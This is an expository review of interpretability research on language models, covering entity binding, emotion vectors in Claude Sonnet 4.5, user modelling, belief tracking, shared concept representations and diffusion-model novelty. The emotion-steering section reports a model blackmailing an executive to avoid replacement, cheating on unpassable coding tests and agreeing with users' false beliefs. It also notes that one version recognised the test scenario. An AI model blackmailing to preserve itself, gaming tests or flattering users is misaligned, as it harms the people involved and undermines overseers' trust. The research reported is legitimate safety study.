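The label's content becomes important when there are more pairs. Feng and Steinhardt had moved the two people's position codes past each other with little effect on the answers, so the label was not simply a token's location in the text. Researchers came to think the label was the pair's place in the order, such as "second". Nikhil Prakash and others, for example, found this kind of retrieval when they studied how models track what characters believe.

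Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order is only part of the explanation. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using between 3 and 20 groups of entities. One prompt said *Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea* and asked what Tim loves. Another said *Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea* and asked what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the model's run on the first, just before the layer where it retrieves the answer. Each possible kind of information in that activation predicts a different answer:

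| Information in the copied activation | Predicted answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's place in the order (second) | *jam* | *Joe loves jam* is second in the first prompt |
| The name in the question (*Ann*) | *ale* | Ann loves ale in the first prompt |
| A pointer to the answer (*pie*) | *pie* | *pie* also occurs in the first prompt |
| None of these | *tea* | The original answer stays |

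All three kinds of information affected the answers. With 20 groups in Gemma 2 2B, order dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the answers for those in the middle. Many other answers came from groups near the right one, as if the model represented position only roughly. The name and the pointer were more precise and partly compensated for this imprecision.

The pointer is needed because attention gives each token access only to itself and earlier tokens. In *Tim loves tea*, *Tim* comes before *tea*, so the activation at *Tim* can't contain information about *tea*. To answer *Who loves tea?*, a model therefore cannot find Tim by searching for a token that holds both. To check that the pointer was not just the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second prompt whose answer, *cod*, did not occur in the first. Copying the activation from the second prompt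 into the first at the same layer did not make the model output *cod*, but copying it one layer later did. The earlier activation therefore contained a reference that the model could not resolve in the new text.

They then combined the three in a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i=w_P\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_L\,\mathbf 1[i=i_L]+w_R\,\mathbf 1[i=i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on the group $i_P$ indicated by order, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the position. The other terms add a fixed amount to the groups that the name and the pointer select. The formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B after such interventions scored 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions from order alone, without the bell curve, scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

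When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, information about order almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the name became less effective. They suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### How recall declines as pairs are added

In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many pairs small models can keep apart. They gave each model a list that assigned tasks to people, then some distracting text, and asked for one person's task. Their measure, $K_{50}$, is the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from its level with one pair to chance. Recall declined gradually, without a sharp limit. Across 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters,

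$$K_{50}\propto N^{0.82}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size goes with about 1.8 times as many pairs. The uncertainty is large, since the models come from only four families and the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 1.25.

A coarser test of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters found limits from 3 pairs to at least 24, the most it could measure. The median limit was 3 pairs for models with older training methods and 16 for those with newer ones. In the older Pythia family, the limit stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, so size alone did not help. The two tests gave different results for some models, such as OPT-1.3B, which reached 10 pairs in the coarser test and 38 in the other. The tests measure only answers, so they can't show which part of retrieval fails, and they don't cover today's largest models.

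### Bindings that a model holds but does not use

Probes can easily overstate how many bindings a model can use. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each implying one of 15 traits, such as *brave* or *calm*. They trained probes to read every character's trait from a middle layer's activations at the periods in the text. The probes almost always identified the trait of the character being described, and they also did well on the previous character's trait. The model represented these two traits in nearly unrelated directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

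The model used both slots to answer who came after Alice or whether two neighboring characters have conflicting traits. It used only the current-entity slot to answer whether anyone in the story is tall, although a probe could also find the answer in the other slot.

This limitation matters when a sentence binds one word to two people. In *Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food*, the word *food* is bound to both Alice and Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey followed this sentence with *Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks* and asked models what Bob prepares. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o struggled with such questions, but the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them. The researchers did not establish how the newer models do this.

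A similar gap appears when the facts change partway through a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined stories in which objects are put into and taken out of boxes. In Llama 70B, probes at the token naming the box could detect that an object had been removed, but changing this information there did not change the model's answer. The model instead used a signal at the object's token for removals, and one at the box's token for objects put into a box. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) identified a group of attention heads in Gemma 9B that helps redirect retrieval from one binding to another. Swapping these heads' attention patterns between prompts affected which binding the model retrieved.

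## How models represent people, moods and social situations

Predicting what Ann says next requires more than the fact that she has the key, because her words also depend on what she knows, how she feels and what others expect of her. A frustrated customer phrases a request differently from a satisfied one, and a waiter answers a question about soup differently from a doctor.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes how such things enter the training text. Each document comes from someone whose beliefs and desires lead to an intention, which that person then puts into words. The internet as a whole is full of contradictions, but a single document is usually coherent. The words so far therefore reveal something about the author, which helps predict the next word. If $a$ stands for a kind of author,

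$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_a p(a\mid x_{\le t})\,p(x_{t+1}\mid a,x_{\le t})$$

Suppose half of a company's customer messages are angry and half are satisfied, and the next word is *cancel* in 60% of the angry ones but only 5% of the satisfied ones. A model that ignores mood can do no better than predict a 32.5% chance of *cancel* every time, which gives an average loss of 0.63 on whether the word appears. Distinguishing the moods lowers that loss to 0.44. Training therefore rewards features that track mood, as long as the earlier text gives some sign of it, but only experiments can show whether models develop them.

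### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, on topics such as a towed car or a rejected scholarship application. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behavior, dialogue and circumstances.

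Let $\bar h_e$ be the average activation over the stories for emotion $e$, leaving out the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion may not be apparent yet. The emotion vector is

$$v_e=(I-UU^{\top})\Big(\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}\Big)$$

The subtraction removes what the stories share across emotions. The columns of $U$ are the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral dialogues, and removing them reduces the influence of things unrelated to emotion. Most results use vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

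Similar emotions have similar vectors. The main axis of variation among these vectors correlates with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are (0.81), and the second axis correlates with ratings of how intense they are (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues treat this only as a sanity check, because much simpler word vectors might show the same pattern.

A more serious concern is that such a vector may detect words that tend to accompany an emotion. Banning the emotion words does not rule this out, since sad stories could still mention more funerals. To test this, the researchers changed only a number in otherwise identical prompts. In one, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and wants help getting more. The *terrified* vector was more active for the dangerous dose, and mood words cannot explain the difference because they are the same in both versions.

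Another probe was less reliable. Sofroniew and colleagues trained it to identify a character's emotion even when the character hides it or talks about something else. Across five kinds of generated dialogue, it identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of cases, compared with 7% by chance. In ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues, even though it did well on dialogues that were not in its training data.

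### Where in the network emotions appear

The difference between the two Tylenol doses appeared only in later layers. Early layers mostly reflect the emotional tone of nearby words. They respond similarly to a user who is feeling an emotion and one who is *not* feeling it, whereas in late layers the vector falls to nearly zero for the second user. Late layers also retain a mood from earlier in the text. When a user said a marriage had been going well or badly and then described an anniversary party in identical words, the late layers still represented the two cases differently during the description. This agrees with the probes of single words, in which pleasantness was easiest to read in later layers.

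The vectors also predict the tone of a reply before the model starts writing it. In a chat transcript, the reply follows the word *Assistant* and a colon. Across eight prompts, the vectors' activity at this colon correlated at 0.87 with their average activity during the reply, compared with 0.59 at the end of the user's message. The *loving* vector became more active at the colon in all eight prompts, including one where the user complained about a useless answer.

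The model uses different, nearly perpendicular directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. These directions are much the same whether the speakers are a user and the Assistant or "Person 1" and "Person 2", so they aren't tied to particular characters. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting record of anyone's mood. When a text returned to a person mentioned earlier, the vector for that person's emotion was weak in early layers and grew stronger in later ones. The model seems to look up the emotion when it becomes relevant, much as it retrieves the object bound to a person.

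### How emotion vectors change behavior

The researchers tested whether the model uses these vectors by steering it, which means adding the vectors to its activations. In one test scenario, the model plays a company's AI assistant. It has access to emails showing that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The experiment used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version identified the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. A steering strength of 0.05 means that the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation.

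| Vector | Blackmail at −0.05 | Without steering | Blackmail at +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Desperate* | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| *Calm* | 66% | 22% | 0% |

Steering toward either *happy* or *sad* reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend simply on whether the emotion is pleasant. The *angry* vector increased blackmail at low strength but reduced it at high strength. At high strength, the model tended to tell the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

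In another experiment, the model had to write programs that could not pass their tests by legitimate means. As the strength of the *desperate* vector rose from −0.1 to +0.1, the share of attempts in which it cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. With the *calm* vector, that share fell from about 65% to about 10%. A transcript of cheating under the *desperate* vector contained no visible signs of emotion, so the vector can change the model's behavior without making its tone desperate.

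Adding the *happy*, *loving* or *calm* vector also made the model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, while subtracting any of them made it harsher. When a user claimed to paint future events, the unsteered model politely suggested that it was coincidence. With the *loving* vector added, it encouraged the belief.

These interventions show that the vectors influence such behavior and are not just readable, though Sofroniew and colleagues note that other representations are certainly involved too.

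### Does the model feel anything?

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning behavior modeled on that of people under the influence of an emotion and driven by representations of emotion concepts. They take no position on whether the model feels anything. Steering cannot settle the question, because a vector for desperation could make the model write as a desperate character would whether or not the model experiences anything.

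In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term for what these models have. In people, emotions evaluate a situation and reorganize how the mind works, for example by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions. Goldenberg and Gross see partial evidence in Claude for the evaluation but not for the reorganization. They also point out that brain studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, so a fixed vector for fear looks to them more like a learned concept than an emotion.

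Some of this consistency comes from the method. Averaging 1,200 stories produces one vector per emotion, however much the stories differ, so the vectors cannot show whether the model represents every case of fear alike. Researchers could test the claim about reorganization. The sequence of operations in a transformer is fixed, as Goldenberg and Gross say, but how much weight its attention heads give each token depends on the activations. Researchers could check whether the *afraid* vector concentrates that weight on fewer tokens. Such a result would make the comparison with human emotion closer, but would not show that the model feels fear.

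### What models infer about the user

Chatbots also adapt to who the user seems to be. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a "user model" inside LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models play users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes, generating 13,900 conversations. After each conversation they added *I think the age of this user is*, or the equivalent for another trait, and trained linear probes on the last token. The best probes were right 94–98% of the time on new conversations, and accuracy was generally higher in deeper layers.

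Because the added words ask for the trait, these probes may measure what the model can infer on request rather than what it infers without being asked. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second set at the end of the user's own message. This set was slightly less accurate but better for steering. With the second set, GPT-4 correctly matched the answers in a pair to the traits they were steered toward 93–100% of the time, compared with 80–93% for the original probes and 50% by guessing. In one example, the chatbot offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's social class to low.

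In a study with 19 real users, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. But all the participants had college degrees and nearly all were adults under 65, so always answering "female adult with a college education" would have scored over 80%. The mistakes are more informative because they can show how the model is treating the user. For example, the dashboard classified one man as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses to him.

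More recent studies support the link to behavior. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction for the user's expertise in three open models, and steering along it raised the reading level of their answers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the neurons that led a model to label a user who lifts heavy weights as male. The model had to enter the user's gender in a form, so the experiment does not show that it guesses gender without being asked. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* cites evidence that leading models adapt to the user's apparent identity but rarely mention it, which would make their guesses hard to notice from their answers alone.

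### What a character believes

Psychologists use stories about false beliefs to test whether children understand other minds. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used such stories to study language models. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker who didn't hear the order replaces it with almond milk. The story has two versions, and Noor sees the swap in only one of them. The researchers followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains.

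| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True in fact | True according to Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

The design partly addresses the objection about wording. Neither *almond* nor *does not see* is enough by itself to determine whether Noor would agree with the statement, so a probe that detected only one of them would be right half the time.

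Zhu and colleagues trained probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct to predict whether a statement was true and whether a character believed it. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance at predicting the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

The model made little use of this information. When asked what a character believed, it answered correctly in 95% of stories where the character saw the change, but only 33% where the character didn't. The researchers then steered the model toward cases in which a statement is true for the character but false in fact. Accuracy on false beliefs rose to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85%. The model got both versions of a story right 58% of the time, up from 31%. Steering in random directions had almost no effect.

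The same method worked less well in DeepSeek-7B. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of cases where the model got both versions right barely changed, from 37% to 38%. The intervention may simply have made this model more likely to answer with the outdated belief.

Good scores on such tests can also be fragile. Zhu and colleagues cite work from 2023, including a paper by Tomer Ullman, in which models failed after trivial changes to the stories. In their own comparison, GPT-4 got both versions right 97% of the time when it had to infer a character's belief from what the character saw, but only 40% of the time when it had to infer it from what the character did. These models are old, but a higher score from a newer model would not by itself show how that model reached its answers.

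### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the computation in the 80-layer model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The researchers then ask what Carla believes her container holds. The model finds the answer in four steps:

1. In layers 20–34, the tokens for the characters and containers encode their order. Carla and her container are both second.
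2. In layers 33–38, the token *coffee* holds these order labels together with its own.
3. After the question, the last token holds the labels for Carla and her container. Attention matches them with those at *coffee* and retrieves the drink's label, "second", which stays at the last token in layers 34–52.
4. In layers 52–56, attention uses this label to find *coffee* and copies the word to the last token.

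To check the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues used a second story with new drinks and the characters in reverse order, where the right answer was *tea*, the first drink. They copied the activation at the last token from this story into the run on the original story. When copied after layer 56, it made the model answer *tea*. When copied between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer *beer*, the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both stories. An association between names and drinks would not produce this answer, so the activation copied at these layers must have contained a position rather than a word.

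A further step handles what characters can see. When asked what Bob believes about Carla's container, the model should answer *unknown* if neither can see the other, but *coffee* if the story adds that Bob can see Carla. Copying activations from a story where Bob can see Carla changed the answer from *unknown* to the drink. This worked at the sentence about visibility in layers 10–23, and at the question and answer after layer 31. In between, it worked only when the researchers changed both places together. This suggests that the later tokens retrieve information from the visibility sentence in those layers, though the researchers could not determine exactly what information.

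The experiments show that the model can answer questions about these stories correctly without relying on surface associations. They don't show that its method still works when the stories are reworded, because the researchers analyzed only stories that the model had answered correctly, nearly all from a fixed template. Each container is also filled only once, so an unaware character doesn't know what is inside, rather than holding a false belief about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the model also uses the mechanism on the collection that includes Noor's story. To explain the model's fragility, researchers would also have to trace how it produces wrong answers.

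### The Assistant's point of view

A model has no role of its own in a story about Bob and Carla, but in a chat it writes the words of the Assistant, a character that developers shape in post-training, after the model has learned to predict text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens to compare a Claude model before and after post-training.

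One test compared the post-trained model with the earlier version on a Tylenol prompt like the one described above. At the word *is* in *all my pain is gone*, the post-trained model's readout included *safe* for the normal dose and *dangerous* and *WARNING* for the overdose. The earlier version's readout contained words such as *pain* and *feels* for both doses. In nine other prompts, users mentioned a recent death in passing while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. Words such as *sorry* and *grief* ranked at or near the top of the post-trained model's readout while it was processing the user's message. In the earlier version, they mostly appeared only after the reply began.

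A likely reason is that a post-trained model no longer has to predict the user's next word, so it can use those token positions to prepare its reply. However, the early reaction does not seem necessary for an empathetic answer, since both versions gave similarly sympathetic replies. The lens shows that the reaction is present early, but not whether it affects the reply.

This result is compatible with the finding that emotion vectors don't belong to any particular character. The Assistant can share its emotion vectors with other characters while post-training changes which reactions appear, and when. Sofroniew and colleagues found such a change too. In both neutral and emotionally charged conversations, post-training made vectors such as *brooding* and *reflective* more active just before replies, and *playful* and *spiteful* less active.

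Gurnee and colleagues also found signs that the post-trained model registers departures from the Assistant's usual behavior. When the model played another character, *fictional* and *disclaimer* often appeared in the readout at the start of its turn. In another experiment, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, choosing an option it had previously rejected. *BUT* then appeared prominently in the readout, far more than in the version before post-training. Yet in 88% of cases the model argued for the option, so the conflict was not visible in the text.

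## How reusable features produce sensible answers to new prompts

People often give language models prompts that nobody has written before, and usually get a sensible answer. Features for entities, relations and moods could explain this if a model can use them in combinations that never occurred in its training data. The argument has four steps:

1. A new prompt is mostly a new combination of parts that the model has met many times, such as words, topics, kinds of text and kinds of question.
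2. Deeper layers represent these parts by features that discard many surface differences, so unfamiliar wording can still activate familiar features.
3. Later computations use these features as input, and they accept any content in the right format, whatever prompt it came from.
4. A combination that the model has never seen can therefore get a suitable answer.

Sharing a representation can greatly reduce the number of connections a model has to learn. Suppose a model can recognize France in 20 ways, from its name in several languages to a mention of the Louvre, and can answer 50 kinds of question about a country. If every way of recognizing France needed its own connection to every kind of question, the model would have to learn 1,000 connections. With one shared representation of France in between, it needs only 70. Networks that learn nested data from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs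 benefit from a similar reduction.

An invented request shows how the steps might fit together: *Write a shipping forecast explaining why a penguin would make a poor locksmith.* The shipping forecast is a British radio bulletin that gives the wind, weather and visibility for each sea area in clipped phrases. A suitable answer might begin *Dogger, Fisher: flippers, no fingers. Grip poor, occasionally very poor. Lock picks falling slowly.* The training data probably contains no forecast about penguins and locks, but it does contain forecasts, facts about penguins and descriptions of locksmiths' work. Early and middle layers could activate features for flippers and for delicate work with the fingers. Because the request is for a reason, the conflict between these could become relevant, and features for the forecast's style could then shape the wording. From 3,000 parts (1,000 kinds of text,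 1,000 animals and 1,000 jobs), people could make a billion requests of this form. A real model might arrive at its answer differently from this illustration.

### Shared meaning grows with context

The second step is that features discard surface differences. Evidence from translation supports this, since versions of a text in different languages share many features in the middle layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) revisits this finding and reports that the overlap increases with the length of the text. Overlap here is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one.

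Stray activations, or features unrelated to meaning, such as those for position in the text, could have caused the increase by distorting the score. To check, the researchers took paragraphs in English and French and compared the first sentences with each other, then the last sentences. Last sentences are not longer than first ones on average, so such distortions should have affected both about equally. But the last sentences usually shared more features than the first ones did, whereas in unrelated paragraphs they shared fewer.

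Both results suggest that a model represents the content of a passage more fully as it processes more of it. A long prompt may therefore help a model handle unfamiliar wording. Anthropic presents these findings as preliminary. They concern only features, so they do not show that the model's answers also improve.

### Replacing an unspoken step

If later computations accept any content in the right format, replacing one concept with another inside the model should produce the answer that fits the replacement. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports many experiments that test this by exchanging the Jacobian lens directions of two words and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

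One prompt was *The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is*. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *spider* appeared in the lens readout, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped *spider* for *ant*, the answer changed from 8 to 6. The prompt still mentioned webs, so the computation that supplies the number of legs must have relied on the concept in the activation rather than on the words. Similar swaps worked for quite different tasks:

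| Task | Concept in the readout | Replacement | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the legs of the animal that spins webs | *spider* | *ant* | 8 becomes 6 |
| Add a line that rhymes with *The soldier marched into the night* | *fight* | *light* | *coming fight* becomes *morning light* |
| Give the opposite of *small* in Chinese | *big*, *bigger* (in English) | *long*, *longer* | The Chinese word for *big* becomes the one for *long* |

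In the rhyming task, the swap also changed a word before the rhyme, from *coming* to *morning*. The model had evidently chosen the rhyme in advance and was fitting the rest of the line to it.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested 50 questions that require one unspoken intermediate step. They chose each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

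Replacing intermediate concepts, such as *spider* with *ant*, took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than replacing the answers themselves, such as *8* with *6*, so the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. If the concept swap had worked only because the direction for *spider* contained a little of the direction for *8*, and the direction for *ant* a little of the direction for *6*, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

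The format in which the model represents a concept also matters. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a second representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it, without using the lens. They split this representation into a part that a few lens directions can express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed. So most of what the model represents about a concept such as China is not in the format that these later computations use.

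### One replacement, many questions

A shared format should also let one swap work for several questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that name France and ask for its capital, main language or continent. When they made the same swap from *France* to *China* in each prompt, the model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

The researchers repeated the test with 16 types of question, four each about countries, months, animals and number words. Of 192 swaps, 76 made the fitting answer the model's first choice. When they doubled the strength of the swap, 101 did. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 between number words did. Swaps between months sometimes succeeded, and swaps between animals rarely did.

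The failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the answer for the original concept, though the intended answer often moved up the ranking without reaching the top. This explains why doubling the strength of the swap helped.

For number words, Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may handle small numbers outside the shared format, which would be a real exception to the argument. Or it may represent them along directions that differ from those the lens assigns to the number words, which would only be a limitation of the lens.

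Some failures come from the tool, because the Jacobian lens has one direction per token and many names consist of several tokens. The researchers therefore built the template lens, which derives a direction for a whole word from passages that lead up to it. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered *Russian*. After the researchers used the template lens to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, it answered *German*. In a test with 112 pairs of concepts, the Jacobian lens did much worse on names of several tokens, while the template lens did about equally well on short and long names. The overall success rates therefore probably underestimate how often the model uses a shared format.

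The model's weights offer separate evidence. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it amplified single neurons' output directions no more than random ones. One would expect this if many later computations read the same format, although the measurement tests each direction alone and real activations contain many at once.

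All these swaps insert facts that must have been in the training data, such as the capital of China and the number of legs an ant has, so they don't show that the model can answer a question whose content is new. But the swaps did create new combinations inside the network, such as a prompt about webs with an activation for an ant. Later computations handled these combinations in most of the two-step questions, which supports the third step of the argument but not yet the conclusion.

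### Flexible and automatic tasks

Some of what a model does doesn't depend on these representations. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, followed by one of several tasks. They swapped *Spanish* for *French* at the question's tokens.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
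| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say *hello* in it | *Hola* | *Bonjour* |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence, and the model still detected it after the swap. Across eight passages, swaps almost always changed the answers in the first four tasks but had little effect on the last two. The word *Spanish* appeared in the readout about equally often in every task, so the last two are another case in which information is readable but not used.

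Gurnee and colleagues describe the first group of tasks as flexible and the second as automatic. The model has continued Spanish texts many times in training, so it may have dedicated machinery that does this without a general-purpose representation of the language. It can't have dedicated machinery for every question someone might ask about Spanish.

A second experiment used the length of a line of text. When the model continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping each count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how many characters the line had, numbers did appear in the readout, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked which letter the number begins with, the swap changed its answer from *F* to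 *S*. The model can therefore put information into the shared format when a question requires it. The results also show that swapping numbers can work, at least for larger numbers and in some tasks.

To test how much depends on the shared format, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, Sonnet 4.5 failed nearly all the two-step questions. Its scores barely changed on multiple-choice questions, classifying the sentiment of a text and finding an answer in a passage. But it scored well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, analogies, summaries and sonnets. It did much better on math problems when it could write out the intermediate steps, probably because it then didn't have to hold them in its activations.

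The penguin forecast would probably need both kinds of processing. Grammar and spelling can run automatically, but finding a conflict between a penguin's body and a locksmith's work is closer to the tasks that failed. This prediction is uncertain because Gurnee and colleagues cannot say in advance which tasks will need the shared format. They even suggest defining an automatic task as one that does not need it, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks survive the removal. The experiments with Spanish and line length avoid this problem because people would call those tasks flexible or automatic before seeing the results.

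### Inferring that a rule has changed

A model may also have to work out from the prompt which rule applies. Zeng and Wang studied this with a guessing game for people and language models. On each turn, the player sees one of four nonsense words, such as *baf* or *teq*, and answers *left* or *right*. A correct answer earns $5 or $25, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Every 15 to 32 turns, the correct answer for every word switches to the other side without warning.

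When the answers switch, a player who has memorized an answer for each word has to relearn all four, while a player who has understood that the answers switch together can get the rest right after one mistake. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the player's first answers to words that hadn't come up since the switch were right more often than chance.

The researchers tested 11 open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models showed inference more often, but people showed it more often than any group of models. The comparison favors people because the researchers excluded 17 of the 58 participants for scoring below 80% over the whole game, while the models only had to do better than chance just before each switch.

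The researchers then tested whether the models represented the current rule in the same way for every word. They trained a simple classifier to read the rule from activations for two of the words and tested it on the other two. It was right 85% of the time in sessions with inference and 75% in the rest. In the top third of the layers, the figures were 92% and 81%. In sessions with inference, the directions that separated the two rules were also closer to parallel across words, which is what the abstraction score measures. In both groups, the word the model had just seen could be read over 99% of the time, so the difference was specific to the rule rather than a sign of better representations overall.

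This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because larger models tended to show both more inference and a more regular representation of the rule. Zeng and Wang therefore trained the models in two ways. One was ordinary next-token prediction on records of the game. The other rewarded the models only for keeping certain directions parallel. For example, the direction from one rule to the other had to be the same whatever the response and the payoff.

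| Training | Sessions with inference | First answers correct after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 45% |
| Predicting records of the game | 76.1% | 77% |
| Keeping directions parallel | 43.2% | 63% |

The last column gives accuracy on the first word that had not appeared since the switch. The untrained models scored below 50% because they often kept applying the old rule.

Learning to predict the game also made the directions more parallel, although that training did not require it. The second kind of training worked best in the deeper layers. It raised accuracy by 21 percentage points when applied to the top third of the network and by 17 in the middle third. In the lowest third the gain was 5 points, which could have been due to chance.

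These interventions are some evidence that abstract geometry helps a model apply a rule to unseen cases. But the training and the test used the same game, so the results show transfer to new words and sequences, not to new kinds of problem. The training program also had to be given the rule in force on each turn to make the directions parallel, so some of the gain may come from learning to detect the rule rather than from how the model arranges its representation of the rule.

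### New pictures from old patches

For image generators, there is an explanation of novelty that does not need high-level features. It starts from the fact that a diffusion model with a perfect training result could not make anything new. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with the best possible denoiser for a fixed set of training pictures $x_i$. Given a noisy picture $z=ax+b\varepsilon$, its estimate of the clean picture is a weighted average of the training pictures:

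$$\hat x(z)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\|z-ax_i\|^2/2b^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|z-ax_j\|^2/2b^2}}$$

The closer $z$ is to a training picture, the more weight that picture gets, and the next step moves $z$ closer still. Eventually one picture's weight is almost 1, and the result is a copy of that picture.

Real diffusion models do produce new pictures, so they must fall short of this ideal in some useful way. Kamb and Ganguli attribute it to two restrictions of convolutional networks. Each pixel of the output depends only on a patch of the input around it, and the network applies the same rule at every position. Under these restrictions, the best denoiser makes a separate estimate for each pixel $p$:

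$$\hat x_p(z)=\sum_q w_{p,q}\,q_0,\qquad w_{p,q}\propto e^{-\|z_p-aq\|^2/2b^2}$$

Here $z_p$ is the noisy patch around the pixel, $q$ runs over all patches from all the training pictures, and $q_0$ is the pixel at the center of $q$. The weights for each pixel add up to 1. Distant parts of the picture can now converge to patches from different training pictures and different positions, forming a mosaic whose neighboring patches fit together.

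In the simplest example, the training set consists of one black picture and one white one. The unrestricted denoiser can produce only these two. The restricted denoiser, with patches of 3 × 3 pixels, can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority color of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, but a single black pixel on a white background does not. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with the size of the picture, even though the denoiser has no features for stripes or any other shape.

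The theory also predicts the images that particular networks generate. Kamb and Ganguli trained convolutional diffusion models on small pictures of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. They fitted the patch size at each noise level to the trained network, then gave the formula and the network the same starting noise. In the median case, the formula accounted for 89–96% of the variation in the network's pixels, depending on the network and the pictures. For faces, one network matched a version of the formula that takes each patch only from the same position in the training pictures, presumably because eyes and mouths are always in similar places.

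The patches shrink as the noise falls, to less than about five pixels across near the end of the process. Distant parts of a picture then develop independently. This explains a well-known mistake in generated images, the wrong number of limbs. Both the formula and the networks produced trousers with three legs and shirts with three sleeves, often from the same starting noise.

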